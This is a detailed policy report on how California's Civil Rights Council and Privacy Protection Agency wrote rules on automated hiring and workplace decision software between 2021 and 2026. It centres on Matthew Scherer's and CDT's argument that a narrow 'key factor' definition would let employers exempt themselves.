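# Matthew Scherer and the Center for Democracy and Technology on California's rules for automated decisions about workers

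## Two agencies, two laws, and Scherer's part in the rulemaking

Between 2021 and 2025, two California state bodies wrote rules on software that makes or shapes decisions about workers. The Civil Rights Council applied the state's employment discrimination law to such software. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote its rules under the state's privacy law. Those rules give people notice of the software, access to information about its use on them and, in some cases, a way to opt out. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who then led the Workers' Rights Project at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), spoke in the privacy proceeding. He argued that the CPPA's definition of the software would let companies exempt themselves.

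Both agencies had to consider which rules apply to a common kind of hiring decision. For example, a company receives 200 applications for a job. Software scores each résumé and selects 80 people for an interview. A hiring manager looks over the list and signs it without changing anything.

The Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), California's main law against discrimination in employment and housing, makes an employer liable for a discriminatory result whether or not it used software. It applies even if the manager never thought about the scores. The automated-decision rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) apply to a particular kind of technology, so the privacy agency had to define that technology and address the manager's role in the definition. If a manager's signature is enough for the software to count as only an aid, the 120 people who got no interview may never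 learn that it scored them.

### The discrimination law

FEHA forbids employers to discriminate because of race, religion, national origin, disability, sex, gender identity, age, sexual orientation or veteran status, among other characteristics. The Civil Rights Council writes the regulations for applying the act. The council is part of California's Civil Rights Department, which provides it with staff, enforces the act and takes complaints from the public. When the proceeding began, the council was called the Fair Employment and Housing Council, and the department was called the Department of Fair Employment and Housing (DFEH).

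An employer can break this law intentionally, for example by turning people away because they are women. An employer can also break it unintentionally, through a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and it doesn't depend on the employer's intent. The California Civil Rights Council's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the published explanation of its proposal, states that "adverse impact" means the same thing.

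Suppose that 100 of the 200 applicants are men and 100 are women, and that the software puts through 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rate is 50 percent for men and 30 percent for women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6. The software had no data on anyone's sex, but it may have favored a hobby, a college or an unbroken work history that was more common among the men. The federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which the Council consulted for its own definition, describe adverse impact as a "substantially different rate of selection". Under their rule of thumb, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is evidence of adverse impact. If the software had put through 45 women instead of 30, the ratio would have been 0.9, which is above that threshold.

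A ratio of 0.6 does not by itself decide a case. The employer can argue that the screening was job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that no equally effective method would have discriminated less. But the ratio is calculated the same way whether or not a manager signed off on the decisions. The Council's definition of an automated-decision system (ADS) is consistent with this approach, since it covers a computational process that merely "facilitates human decision-making" about applicants or employees.

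Disability is the exception, because under the Council's existing regulations a worker does not need a statistical comparison to show that a test screens out people with a disability. Brown (2021) pointed this out on CDT's behalf in *Public Hearing on Algorithms & Bias*. One of Brown's examples is a hiring game in which applicants inflate a balloon by hitting the spacebar, supposedly to measure their willingness to take risks. The game will misjudge a person with paralysis or arthritis, but there may be only one such applicant in 200, so selection rates would not reveal the problem.

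### The privacy law

The CCPA passed in 2018 and took effect in 2020. In November 2020 California voters amended it through Proposition 24, which also created the privacy agency. The agency, governed by a five-member board, writes regulations, informs the public, and audits and investigates businesses. The amendments extended the law's protection to employees, independent contractors and job applicants starting in 2023. Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, said at the CPPA's *Pre-Rulemaking Stakeholder Session* (2024) that this coverage is "relatively rare" among American consumer privacy laws. A "consumer" in the documents may therefore well be a warehouse worker or an applicant for a nursing job.

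The law gives these people rights over their personal information, such as the rights to correct it and to limit the use of its sensitive parts. It also requires the agency to write rules on access to, and opting out of, automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). A business that receives an access request must provide "meaningful information" about the logic of the process. Ridhi Shetty, then a policy counsel at CDT, quoted that phrase to the agency in *Statement on behalf of the Center for Democracy & Technology* (Shetty, 2022) and asked it to spell out what automated decision-making covers, including how far people rely on a system's output. The agency gave several different answers in its later drafts.

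The two laws therefore protect the 200 applicants in different ways. FEHA can give the women who missed an interview a claim, if they find out enough to bring one. Under the CCPA, applicants can learn that software scored them, even if the scores were fair. A company could send every privacy notice on time and still discriminate. Using an unbiased tool in secret would raise no problem under FEHA but possibly a serious one under the CCPA. Employers have to plan for both laws. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, judged that the two rulemakings may matter even more for personnel data than for the ordinary consumer data that drew most of the attention.

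### How a California rulemaking runs

An agency usually starts rulemaking informally, with hearings, questions and nonbinding drafts. The Council opened with a hearing on 30 April 2021 on algorithms in employment, housing, lending and healthcare, which DFEH (2021) described as a way to find out whether the regulations needed changing. The privacy agency spent longer at this stage. It sent out questionnaires in the fall of 2021, and JD Supra (2023) reported another round of preliminary questions that closed in March 2023. The agency then issued a first discussion draft on ADMT on 27 November 2023. Hintze Law's *California Issues Discussion Draft of Regulations on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2023) stressed that the formal process had not yet begun.

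Formal rulemaking begins with a published notice, the proposed text and a statement of the reasons for it. The California Civil Rights Council's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), dated 17 May 2024, shows the steps that follow:

1. Anyone may send written comments until a deadline, in this case 5 p.m. on 18 July 2024, and may speak at a public hearing, which the Council held the same day.
2. The agency considers the comments. It may adopt the text much as proposed, or change it.
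3. If it makes changes that are sufficiently related to the original proposal, it must publish the new text with the changes marked and take comments for at least 15 days. This step can repeat.
4. The members vote on the final text.
5. The Office of Administrative Law, a separate state office, reviews the result. It checks matters such as legal authority, clarity and consistency with the statute, and does not judge whether the policy is wise.

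In October 2024 the Civil Rights Council voted to allow 30 days for comment on its modified text instead of the minimum 15, according to the California Workplace Law Blog. It allowed only 15 days when it issued a second set of modifications the following February. Richards (2025), in *California Civil Rights Council 2 24 25*, a letter for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called that process insufficient.

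Both agencies adopted rules. The California Civil Rights Council announced the approval of the employment rules in *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) and credited more than 40 comment letters with helping to shape them. Joglekar, Mushahwar and Wagner (2025) reported in *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* that the privacy agency's board approved its rules unanimously.

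| Year | Employment rules (Civil Rights Council) | Privacy rules (privacy agency) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30 April: hearing on algorithms and bias | Fall: first questionnaires |
| 2022 | Work on drafts | 4 May: stakeholder session on automated decisions |
| 2023 | Work on drafts | 27 March: preliminary comments close. 27 November: first discussion draft |
| 2024 | 17 May: formal notice. 18 July: hearing and comment deadline. October: first modified text | May: three stakeholder sessions. 8 November: board votes to begin formal rulemaking |
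| 2025 | February: second modified text. 27 June: Office of Administrative Law approves. 1 October: rules take effect | 19 February: CDT comments on the formal proposal. 9 May: narrowed draft. 24 July: board adopts the rules. 23 September: Office of Administrative Law approves |
| 2026 | Rules in force | 1 January: rules take effect, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 for businesses already using ADMT |

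### What a public comment can achieve

A comment puts an argument and its evidence into the official file while the agency can still change the text. California law requires the agency to respond to objections and recommendations in a final statement of reasons. Before adopting its rules, the Council also had to determine that no alternative brought to its attention would be more effective, or as effective and less burdensome, and its notice invited people to propose alternatives. Some comments also imply a threat to sue. A letter that the CPPA (2025) published among the comments on its proposal quotes the state's rule that a regulation in conflict with its statute is invalid, which is the ground on which a business group would sue.

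None of this obliges the agency to agree. After the draft of 9 May 2025, a coalition of unions and civil society groups wrote to the privacy agency that it had adopted none of the recommendations in the coalition's January 2025 letter. This later letter, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) as *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment* (2025), came from the losing side, and its signatories had reason to put things starkly. They complained that the agency had conceded more in each new draft to business, which had also been commenting, but they did not call commenting useless.

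Scherer addressed the privacy agency's board on 8 November 2024, at the start of a meeting that took up formal rulemaking later that day. He spoke during the period for subjects not on the agenda, when each speaker had three minutes. The state's open-meetings law barred board members from replying. The CPPA's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2024) records the chair, Jennifer Urban, explaining that "we can only listen". The agency must respond in writing to comments on the formal proposal, and CDT filed one three months later.

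### Scherer, CDT and who said what

Scherer had practiced employment law for both employers and employees and had worked as a judicial clerk and a county prosecutor, according to his Open Markets Institute staff profile, *Matt Scherer*. He wrote about AI regulation before he joined CDT, notably in a 2016 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. CDT is a nonprofit with offices in Washington and Brussels. Foundation grants pay for its research. It argues for tighter rules on companies but also accepts corporate donations, which go toward its general operations and programs.

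The project he led there dealt with two kinds of workplace technology. In *The Promise and the Peril of AI in the Workplace*, testimony to the New York State Assembly, Scherer (2023) identified them as automated tools for employment decisions, and electronic surveillance combined with automated management. The surveillance work came first. In July 2021 he and Lydia X. Z. Brown, a colleague in CDT's privacy and data project, published *Warning* (Brown and Scherer, 2021), a report on "bossware", or software that employers use to watch their workers. *Warning* argued that such monitoring endangers workers' health and safety and that existing laws, though some help, protect workers too little. Hiring software poses a different problem, but in both cases the employer knows what the system does and the worker usually does not, a point that runs through Scherer's later testimony.

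Scherer made his statements on the California rules to the privacy agency while he was at CDT. He has since left and is now a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, though one page on its site calls him a senior fellow. He works there on how governments should respond if the AI investment boom collapses. The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026) places him at the institute in May 2026.

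Brown gave CDT's 2021 statement to the Civil Rights Council on disability and hiring tests. The California Civil Rights Council's *Minutes from Council Meeting on July 18, 2024* (2024) list speakers for employers, employment lawyers, background-check firms and several advocacy groups at the formal hearing, but nobody from CDT. The minutes also record that the Council had received written comments, but don't identify who sent them. So Brown's statement gives CDT's position on discrimination law from before the Council had drafted its rules, and none of its wording should be attributed to Scherer.

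More people spoke for CDT in the privacy proceeding. Shetty appeared first, in May 2022. In February 2024, CDT and 33 other organizations, many of them unions, wrote to the agency in a letter published as CDT's *Joint Letter to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Worker Protections* (2024). They cited the bossware report and asked the agency to cover tools that assist a human decision as well as tools that replace one. Scherer is listed as a speaker at the agency's Sacramento session that May. His testimony on 8 November is the fullest statement of the argument in his own words.

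CDT's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025), filed on 19 February, makes much the same case at greater length and adds requests on risk assessments, notices and appeals. It names no author. A footnote credits Scherer's testimony for the point that an employer could escape the rules through an internal policy giving humans the final say, but the rest can be attributed only to CDT as an institution.

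## The Civil Rights Council's employment rules, 2021 to 2026

Brown told the Council's hearing in April 2021 that many hiring tools already broke California law, and asked the Council to require employers to examine a tool before using it. Brown (2021), in *Statement of Lydia X. Z. Brown*, described two ways the tools shut out disabled applicants. Some tests have a format that certain applicants cannot use. One asks applicants to click on red and green dots, which a color-blind person may be unable to tell apart. Other tools measure things that have little to do with the job. Résumé software may mark down an applicant for an employment gap caused by illness, and video-interview software may mark down a blind or autistic applicant for unusual eye contact.

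Brown's proposal would require an employer to study a tool's design and identify each way it could screen out a disabled person. The employer would then have to offer an accommodation, change the tool or provide another way to apply. If none of these worked, it could not use the tool. Employers would also have to tell applicants about the software and either publish their audits or keep them for the department to inspect.

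Brown warned the Council against safe harbors, which protect employers from lawsuits once they have passed a set test. A recent bill in the legislature would have given employers a safe harbor if their tools passed a validity check and showed no disparate impact on protected groups. The bill counted only groups that made up at least 2 percent of applicants. In a pool of 200, a group would have needed at least four members to count, so a single applicant with paralysis would have been left out.

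### The proposal of May 2024

Three years later the Council proposed rules that went beyond disability. Its definition of an ADS covered any computation that rates, sorts or recommends applicants or employees, makes decisions about them, or merely "facilitates human decision-making". Its examples included screening résumés, using puzzles and games, targeting job advertisements, and analyzing faces or voices in online interviews. It excluded word processors, spreadsheets and map navigation.

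In the example of the 200 applicants, the word "facilitates" covers the software even if the manager also reads every résumé, and nobody has to work out how much weight the manager gave the score.

The Council also wanted the rules to apply to the companies that make and sell the software. Its *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) argues that employers often don't know how a system works or what biases it has, and that the vendor may treat that information as a trade secret. The Council cited a Texas case in which a vendor scored teachers' performance and refused to show the school district its algorithms.

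The proposal therefore defined an employer's "agent" to include third parties that provide services related to hiring decisions or administer an ADS for those decisions. Vendors would have had to keep their own records, including training data and outputs, for four years after the employer last used the system. The Council also proposed to name vendors in the existing ban on aiding and abetting discrimination. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Releases Proposed Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2024) listed the "design, sale, or use" of a system among the ways to break that ban.

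The rules also defined a "proxy" as a technically neutral characteristic "correlated with a basis protected by the Act", such as a zip code, which can correlate with race. "Adverse impact" included any neutral practice that screens out, ranks or prioritizes people on a protected basis. An employer could cite anti-bias testing in its defense, and the quality, recency and scope of the testing would count.

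### Objections and two redrafts

Business groups thought the ADS definition was far too broad. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *Comments Employment Regulations ADS CA Civil Rights Dept Final* (2024), a letter filed on the day of the July hearing, that the definition would cover nearly all software outside the short list of exclusions. At the hearing, a representative of the background-check industry asked the Council to cover only complex self-learning systems. But Ken Wang of the California Employment Lawyers Association, whose members represent workers, urged the Council to resist limiting terms such as "controlling factor" or "substantial factor", according to the Council's minutes.

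In October, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology industry group, asked for such a limit in its letter on the revised draft, *Consideration of First Modified Text of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2024). It proposed covering only systems that played "a substantial role in human decision-making", and complained that even a static computer questionnaire would otherwise count as an ADS. The Council kept "facilitates" but tied the definition to decisions about an "employment benefit", which is narrower than covering anything that "impacts applicants or employees".

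The U.S. Chamber also disputed the Council's authority and its estimate that the rules would add no costs beyond those of existing law. The Chamber argued that storing the data and defending lawsuits would cost money. It also cited a legislative analysis that a separate bill, AB 2930, would cost state agencies up to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that is weak evidence about the Council's rules. The storage objection is stronger, because an employer that had kept no scores or training data would now have to keep them.

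The October draft satisfied neither side on adverse impact. It now required a "substantial disparity" that disadvantaged a group. The California Civil Rights Council's *Minutes from Council Meeting on October 17, 2024* (2025) record that Claudia Center of the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund objected that this wording could exclude many disabled people's claims. Brown had raised the same problem with statistical comparisons in 2021.

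Seven worker and civil society groups objected on broader grounds in November. They argued in the California Employment Lawyers Association's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Algorithmic Decisionmaking Tools* (2024) that California courts require a "disproportionate adverse effect" and that "substantial" implied a higher standard. For example, if software passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, an employer might concede that women did worse but deny that the disparity was substantial. CCIA also objected to the wording, because two companies could read it differently.

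The groups also objected to the new definition of a proxy, which required a characteristic to be "closely correlated" with a protected one. They preferred "associated with", so that nobody would have to prove the link to a mathematical standard. They also asked the Council to cover combinations of characteristics, because software may infer a person's race or disability from many details that each reveal little on their own.

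In February 2025 the Council deleted the definition of adverse impact and wrote "reserved" in its place. It made no further changes before its final vote on 21 March, when the agenda listed the rules as the "final unmodified text".

| Subject | May 2024 | October 2024 | February 2025, now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | Makes or facilitates a decision that "impacts applicants or employees" | Still covers systems that only facilitate a decision | Makes or facilitates a decision "regarding an employment benefit" |
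| Agent | Includes third parties that provide hiring services or administer an ADS | Performs "a function traditionally exercised by the employer"; may include an ADS's creator | Keeps the "traditionally exercised" phrase; no longer mentions the creator |
| Proxy | Neutral characteristic "correlated" with a protected basis | Characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one | Remains a defined term |
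| Adverse impact | Neutral practice that screens out or ranks people on a protected basis | "Substantial disparity" that disadvantages a group | No definition |
| Anti-bias testing | Evidence for the defense | Results, and the response to them, also count | Lack of testing can also support a claim |
| Records | Four years, for employers and vendors | Separate duty on vendors removed | Four years, for employers and other covered entities |

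### Shetty's assessment of the February draft

Shetty gave CDT's published view of the redrafts in an interview with the legal news service Law360 a week after the Council approved the February text (Ottaway, 2025, *Calif. Draft AI Rules Show Struggle To 'Keep Up' With Tech*). She was not too concerned that the Council had deleted the definition of adverse impact, which other worker advocates had found confusing.

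A change elsewhere in the text gave Shetty "more pause". The Council had replaced earlier drafts' explicit references to disparate impact and discriminatory treatment with the general word "discrimination". Shetty thought this would make it easier for vendors and employers to focus on disparate treatment, meaning intentional discrimination, and pay less attention to disparate impact. She said the rules should explain what disparate impact means for AI in particular. She also saw difficulty in how an agency would hold anyone accountable for it.

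The change did not make disparate impact lawful. The law firm Covington & Burling, on its blog Inside Privacy, reads the final rules as allowing liability without intent where an ADS has a disparate impact. Deleting the definition also removed "substantial disparity" and left the courts with the case law the worker groups preferred. Shetty's worry is more persuasive as a prediction about how employers will comply. A personnel manager who reads only the word "discrimination" may check that the software ignores sex but never calculate the selection rates.

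Shetty also criticized the draft's treatment of vendors. The Council had dropped the sentence under which an agent might include the creator of an ADS. Without it, she said, companies that sell AI tools "can claim that they don't act on employers' behalf". She also noted that the draft no longer had the language on vendors' records and on their liability for aiding and abetting. She thought that vendors should share responsibility and that the draft left it mostly to employers.

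Travis Jang-Busby, a partner at the management-side firm Blank Rome, thought the earlier drafts had been too ambitious. He called it "unfathomable" that a vendor, which may supply many employers and staffing agencies, could be liable to every candidate. He expected another California law, AB 2013, to help fill the gap by making developers disclose information about their training data. But AB 2013 covers generative AI, which the systems that score applicants generally are not, and disclosure would not give a rejected applicant a claim against the vendor.

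Erin Connell of the law firm Orrick, who represents both employers and developers, said it made sense to regulate the two separately because they play different roles. Richards wrote for the U.S. Chamber that the Council had ignored the Chamber's concern about lawsuits against vendors, although the February draft had just removed much of the language that had prompted it.

Scherer is not known to have commented to the Council on any of these drafts. The minutes of July 2024, October 2024 and March 2025 list neither him nor CDT among the speakers. His closest statement on the subject, *Written EEOC Testimony on AI in Employment Decisions* (Scherer, 2023), concerned federal law and came more than a year before the Council's formal proposal. In it, he reminded the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that an employer whose practice has a disparate impact must show that the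 practice is job-related "for the position in question".

### Whether vendors escape

Deleting an example from a regulation does not change the statute, and FEHA itself counts an employer's agents as employers. The California Supreme Court interpreted that rule in 2023 in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*. The plaintiffs were job applicants whose offers depended on a medical screening by an outside company. They sued the company over questions they said were intrusive and unrelated to the job. The court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under FEHA if it has at least five employees and carries out FEHA-regulated activities on the employer's behalf. It declined to list the situations in which an agent would be liable.

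The November letter said the Council had misread *Raines*. The phrase "a function traditionally exercised by the employer" reflects federal decisions that the court had consulted as guides, and the groups wanted the Council to use the court's own test. In a lawsuit, a vendor whose software analyzes the facial expressions of thousands of applicants might argue that employers never traditionally did this, but it would have more trouble denying that FEHA regulates the screening of applicants.

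A vendor's liability will depend on what it does. If the company in the hiring example pays a vendor to receive the 200 résumés, score them and send back 80 names, the vendor is screening applicants for the company, and the definition of an agent still gives "applicant screening" as an example. A vendor has a better defense if it sells a program that the company sets up and runs alone. The developer of a general-purpose model is even further removed from the hiring, since it has no control over an employer's decision to use the model for that purpose. CCIA made that argument in October 2024, but it accepted that a firm that adapts a model specifically for employment decisions might reasonably be liable.

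Lawyers disagreed about the effect of the final wording. Connell said that any third party meeting the definition might be covered, and that the question "would have to be litigated". The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips went further, telling clients in *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules for Automated Decision Systems* that the rules expand liability for agents developing the technology. Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) that the Council had left the extent of developers' liability to the legislature.

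*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, raises the same issue under federal law. A job applicant sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates. According to Law360's *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, Workday denied that developers of such systems could be liable, and the EEOC filed a brief against it. In July 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

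Shetty was therefore right that vendors had gained an argument, but not immunity. A vendor that qualifies as an agent counts as an employer and has an employer's duties, while other vendors no longer have a record-keeping duty of their own under these rules.

### Testing and records under the final rules

The rules treat anti-bias testing as evidence and do not require employers to audit their software. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, a law firm's summary by Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025), however, lists testing among the requirements. According to Inside Privacy, an employer can use its testing to defend itself, and a worker can use the absence of testing to support a claim. The second half of that rule is the clearest change that the worker groups won. Wang had suggested it in October 2024, and the November letter asked for it again.

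In the earlier example, the software passed 50 men and 30 women. If one of the rejected women sued, a recent test that compared several methods could help the employer show that the screening was job-related and that nothing fairer would have worked as well. A test that found the same gap two years earlier would help the woman if the employer had done nothing about it. If the employer had never tested the software, she could point to that as well.

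Employers therefore have a reason to test, though a good result does not settle the case. The Council did not grant the safe harbor that the U.S. Chamber had requested for companies that take reasonable steps to reduce risk. It also did not adopt Brown's proposal that employers investigate every tool before using it. Acceptable selection rates do little to resolve disability cases, which the rules address in a separate provision. According to the Council's summary of that provision, tests, questions or puzzle games that elicit information about a disability may be unlawful medical inquiries.

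Employers and other covered entities must keep employment records, including ADS data, for at least four years. SB 807, a 2021 law, raised the minimum from two years. Inside Privacy lists selection criteria, outputs and audit findings among the records to keep. This gives Brown part of what CDT wanted, namely audits that the department can inspect later. Without the scores of all 200 applicants, a rejected woman may be unable to show the gap in selection rates. She has three years to complain to the department, so the records should still exist when she does. An employer whose vendor holds the scores would be wise to secure access to them by contract.

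### The rules in force

The Council's final vote was unanimous. The California Civil Rights Council's *Minutes from Council Meeting on March 21, 2025* (2025) record thanks from both Wang and the California Chamber of Commerce, though the Chamber still had concerns. Several speakers expected the technology to require further revisions. Waddell and colleagues judged the final rules less burdensome for employers than the original draft.

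No amendment was under way when the rules took effect on 1 October 2025. The California Civil Rights Council's *Minutes from Council Meeting on October 6, 2025* (2026) show that the Council disbanded its Algorithms and Bias Subcommittee, along with a subcommittee on automated systems in housing. In June 2026 the department was still explaining the rules to the public. California CLE Spot's *Regulations on AI Decisions in Employment* (2026) advertised a free class on bias testing and record-keeping by Alexandria Sadler, one of the department's lawyers.

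Neither the minutes nor the advertisement mentions an enforcement case under the new provisions. Such cases may be slow to appear, partly because an applicant who doesn't know that software scored her has little reason to complain. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Hiring Proposal Too Broad, Business Groups Say* (2024) reported that worker advocates had asked the Council in July 2024 to require notices to applicants, but the Council's summary of the final rules lists no such requirement. The department's director can open a case without a worker's complaint. In 2021, Brown urged the department to use that power against tools likely to disadvantage disabled people.

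## Scherer's case against the privacy agency's definition, November 2024 to February 2025

The Civil Rights Council's rules do not require employers to tell applicants about scoring software. The privacy agency's rules could, but only for software that is automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), and the agency narrowed that term between drafts. The CPPA's *Revised Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023), from December of that year, covered systems that "make or execute a decision or facilitate human decisionmaking". The following March, the CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024) covered a tool that merely helped a person decide only if it would "substantially facilitate" the decision, meaning that the person used its output as a "key factor".

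The CPPA kept this wording in its formal proposal, *Proposed Text of Regulations*, dated 22 November 2024. The proposal's one example of a key factor was a score that a human reviewer uses as "a primary factor" in a significant decision, such as one on hiring, pay or dismissal. The definition did not explain how to measure a factor's weight.

In the example of the 200 applicants, the December 2023 wording covers the software as soon as the hiring manager uses its list. The later wording probably covers it too if the manager signs the list unread, because the software has then replaced the manager's judgment. But if the manager also reads the résumés, then interviews 76 of the 80 people the software picked and four other applicants, the company can say that the scores were one consideration among several. The close match may mean that the manager deferred to the software or that both used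 similar criteria, and an outsider would need the company's records to tell which.

The agency tried to stop companies from disguising automated decisions as office work. If a company uses a spreadsheet to analyze statistically what its best managers have in common, then promotes junior staff who share those traits, the spreadsheet counts as automated decisionmaking technology. It does not count if a manager uses it only to combine colleagues' ratings of each candidate. Neither example covers a manager who weighs a program's recommendation against their own judgment.

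Speaking for CDT in 2022, Shetty treated people's reliance on a system's output as one thing the rules should examine. The 2024 draft made that reliance a condition for coverage, and each company would initially judge for itself whether it met the condition.

### Scherer's testimony

On 8 November 2024, Scherer told the board that the definition would "essentially give companies a license to opt themselves out". He called it a "substantial factor" requirement, paraphrasing the draft's "substantially facilitate" and "key factor". His premise, according to the CPPA's transcript, was that workers and regulators often don't know which companies use these tools, and know even less about how they use them.

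Scherer said companies benefit from this ignorance because it lets them avoid responsibility for tools that make mistakes or do harm, so they will use any discretion the rules give them to avoid disclosure. The draft gave them plenty of discretion, since companies "almost always claim" that their tools only make recommendations and that people have the final say. A company could adopt an internal policy telling managers not to rely too much on the software, even if in practice they always followed its recommendations.

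Scherer called the last step a "Catch 22". Once a company decides that its tool is not a substantial factor, it need not disclose the tool, and without disclosure nobody can contest the decision. He feared that the regulations would become "a dead letter" and asked the board to restore the broader definition from the earlier draft.

To show that companies hide behind human reviewers, Scherer cited three reports by the news organization ProPublica on the health insurer Cigna. In his summary, Cigna secretly used an algorithm to reject claims in bulk, although doctors were supposed to review them, and threatened to fire a doctor who objected. The example supports his claim that a human signature can mean very little, but it is weaker evidence about the draft itself. If the doctors approved the algorithm's rejections without reviewing them, the algorithm was at least a key factor, and the draft's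 definition would have covered it. The case illustrates how hard it is for an outsider to learn that no real review took place.

Tim Newman of TechEquity, an advocacy group, also spoke at the meeting and presented more relevant evidence, from research on software that screens tenants. Landlords who had few properties or lower-income tenants were more likely to follow the software's recommendations without further checks. In a survey of 1,100 California tenants, most did not know how landlords made these decisions or whether they used software. The research covered renting rather than hiring, but it found the same deference to software and lack of knowledge about how decisions were made that Scherer described.

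Scherer overstated one part of the argument when he said that "no one would be able to challenge" a company's private decision that its tool was exempt. The privacy agency can audit businesses, an employee can report what really happens, and a plaintiff in a discrimination case can demand internal documents. But all of these depend on somebody first having a reason to look, and the applicants would have been the most likely people to complain.

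Under the earlier definition, a company could still have lied, but the lie would have been easier to prove. Under "facilitate", an investigator has to show that the manager used the scores. Under "key factor", the investigator also has to show how much weight the manager gave them, and an internal policy against relying on them becomes useful evidence for the company. This seems to be the best reason to prefer the broader wording, and it holds even if most companies act in good faith.

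The draft itself also contained a possible answer to Scherer. It stated that ADMT "includes profiling", which it defined as automated processing that evaluates a person, for example by predicting performance at work. Software that scores résumés does that whether or not a manager follows the scores. An applicant could have argued that this provision was enough to make such software ADMT. A company would have replied that profiling still had to meet the main definition, because otherwise the words "substantially facilitate" would have excluded very little. Neither Scherer nor CDT's later comment explored the applicant's reading, and an employer trying to avoid the rules would have been unlikely to adopt it.

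### The evidence from New York

Scherer said that companies appeared to have opted out of New York City's law on hiring software in this way, "according to a study that was released earlier this year". He did not name the study, but CDT cited *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, for the same point in its comment three months later.

The city's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires notices to candidates and an independent bias audit. The audit compares selection rates, much like the 0.6 ratio for the women in the hiring example. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making". The National Law Review noted the resemblance to California's draft.

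Wright and colleagues looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. CDT reported that they found audits for 5 percent (about 20) and notices for 3 percent (about a dozen). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen audits published in the law's first six months.

These numbers are very low, but they don't show that employers used the definition to escape the law. An employer with no published audit might not use scoring software. It might use the software but have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the software does not "substantially" assist its decisions. Or it might know that the law applies and be breaking it. The researchers found no audit for about 370 of the employers. Outsiders can't tell whether, say, 300 of those used no scoring software, in which case the law might be working tolerably well, or used it and exempted themselves,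 in which case the law has failed.

The study is therefore better evidence for the Catch-22 than for Scherer's statement about what had happened in New York. It shows that outsiders cannot check compliance when only the employers who consider themselves covered have to publish anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* overstates employers' discretion over whether the law covers them in calling it "unfettered", because an employer that wrongly exempts itself is still breaking the law, though it may never have to defend its decision.

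Newer evidence comes from the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, is more relevant to Scherer's argument. It reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. As a result, applicants often did not know that software had screened them.

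The audit also points to a different explanation, that the city hardly looked for violations. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible noncompliance, while the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did little proactive enforcement and has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations. If auditors could find 17 possible violations, the law's wording had not exempted every employer. Even with a broader definition, California would still need an agency willing to investigate.

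### What CDT and the labor coalition asked for

CDT's comment of 19 February 2025 made the argument with an example about promotion instead of hiring. In the example, an employer gives its staff an automated personality test and relies heavily on the results to choose whom to promote, although the new job doesn't require the traits the test measures. The employer also considers supervisors' written reviews, giving them varying weight. It could then conclude that the test is not a key factor and tell no one about it. An employee who is denied the promotion might ask to see the reviews but would have no reason to ask about the test.

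CDT accepted the agency's stated purpose of addressing the harm when people "significantly rely" on such systems. But it objected that companies would read "key factor" and "primary factor" so narrowly that most uses, if not all, would fall outside the definition. It recommended a definition already in the State Administrative Manual, which sets rules for California's own agencies. That definition covers a computational process that produces a score, classification or recommendation, if someone uses it "to assist or replace human discretionary decision-making" and it "materially impacts" people.

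Scherer wanted the agency's earlier wording back, while the manual's definition adds a test of consequences. The score in the hiring example clearly assists the manager, and 120 people lose the chance of an interview, so the manual's definition would normally cover the software however much weight the manager gave the score. But the words "materially impacts" leave a company some room to argue that a score the manager mostly ignored had no material effect.

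A labor coalition had proposed a way to close that gap. In its letter of 9 January, which the screenwriters' union WGA (2025) published, the coalition also recommended the manual's definition, but wanted "material impact" to mean what the draft meant by "significant decision" and "profiling". A tool used in hiring would then qualify because of the kind of decision involved. The coalition pointed out that the state already used the definition in its guidelines for buying generative AI.

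The coalition made Scherer's argument in similar terms, writing that an employer could "self-certify itself out of coverage". It added that advisory tools can do as much harm as fully automated ones, and that reliance varies so much from case to case that fine distinctions are hard to draw. It cited an April 2024 Politico article by Scherer and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, *Are These States About to Make a Big Mistake on AI?*

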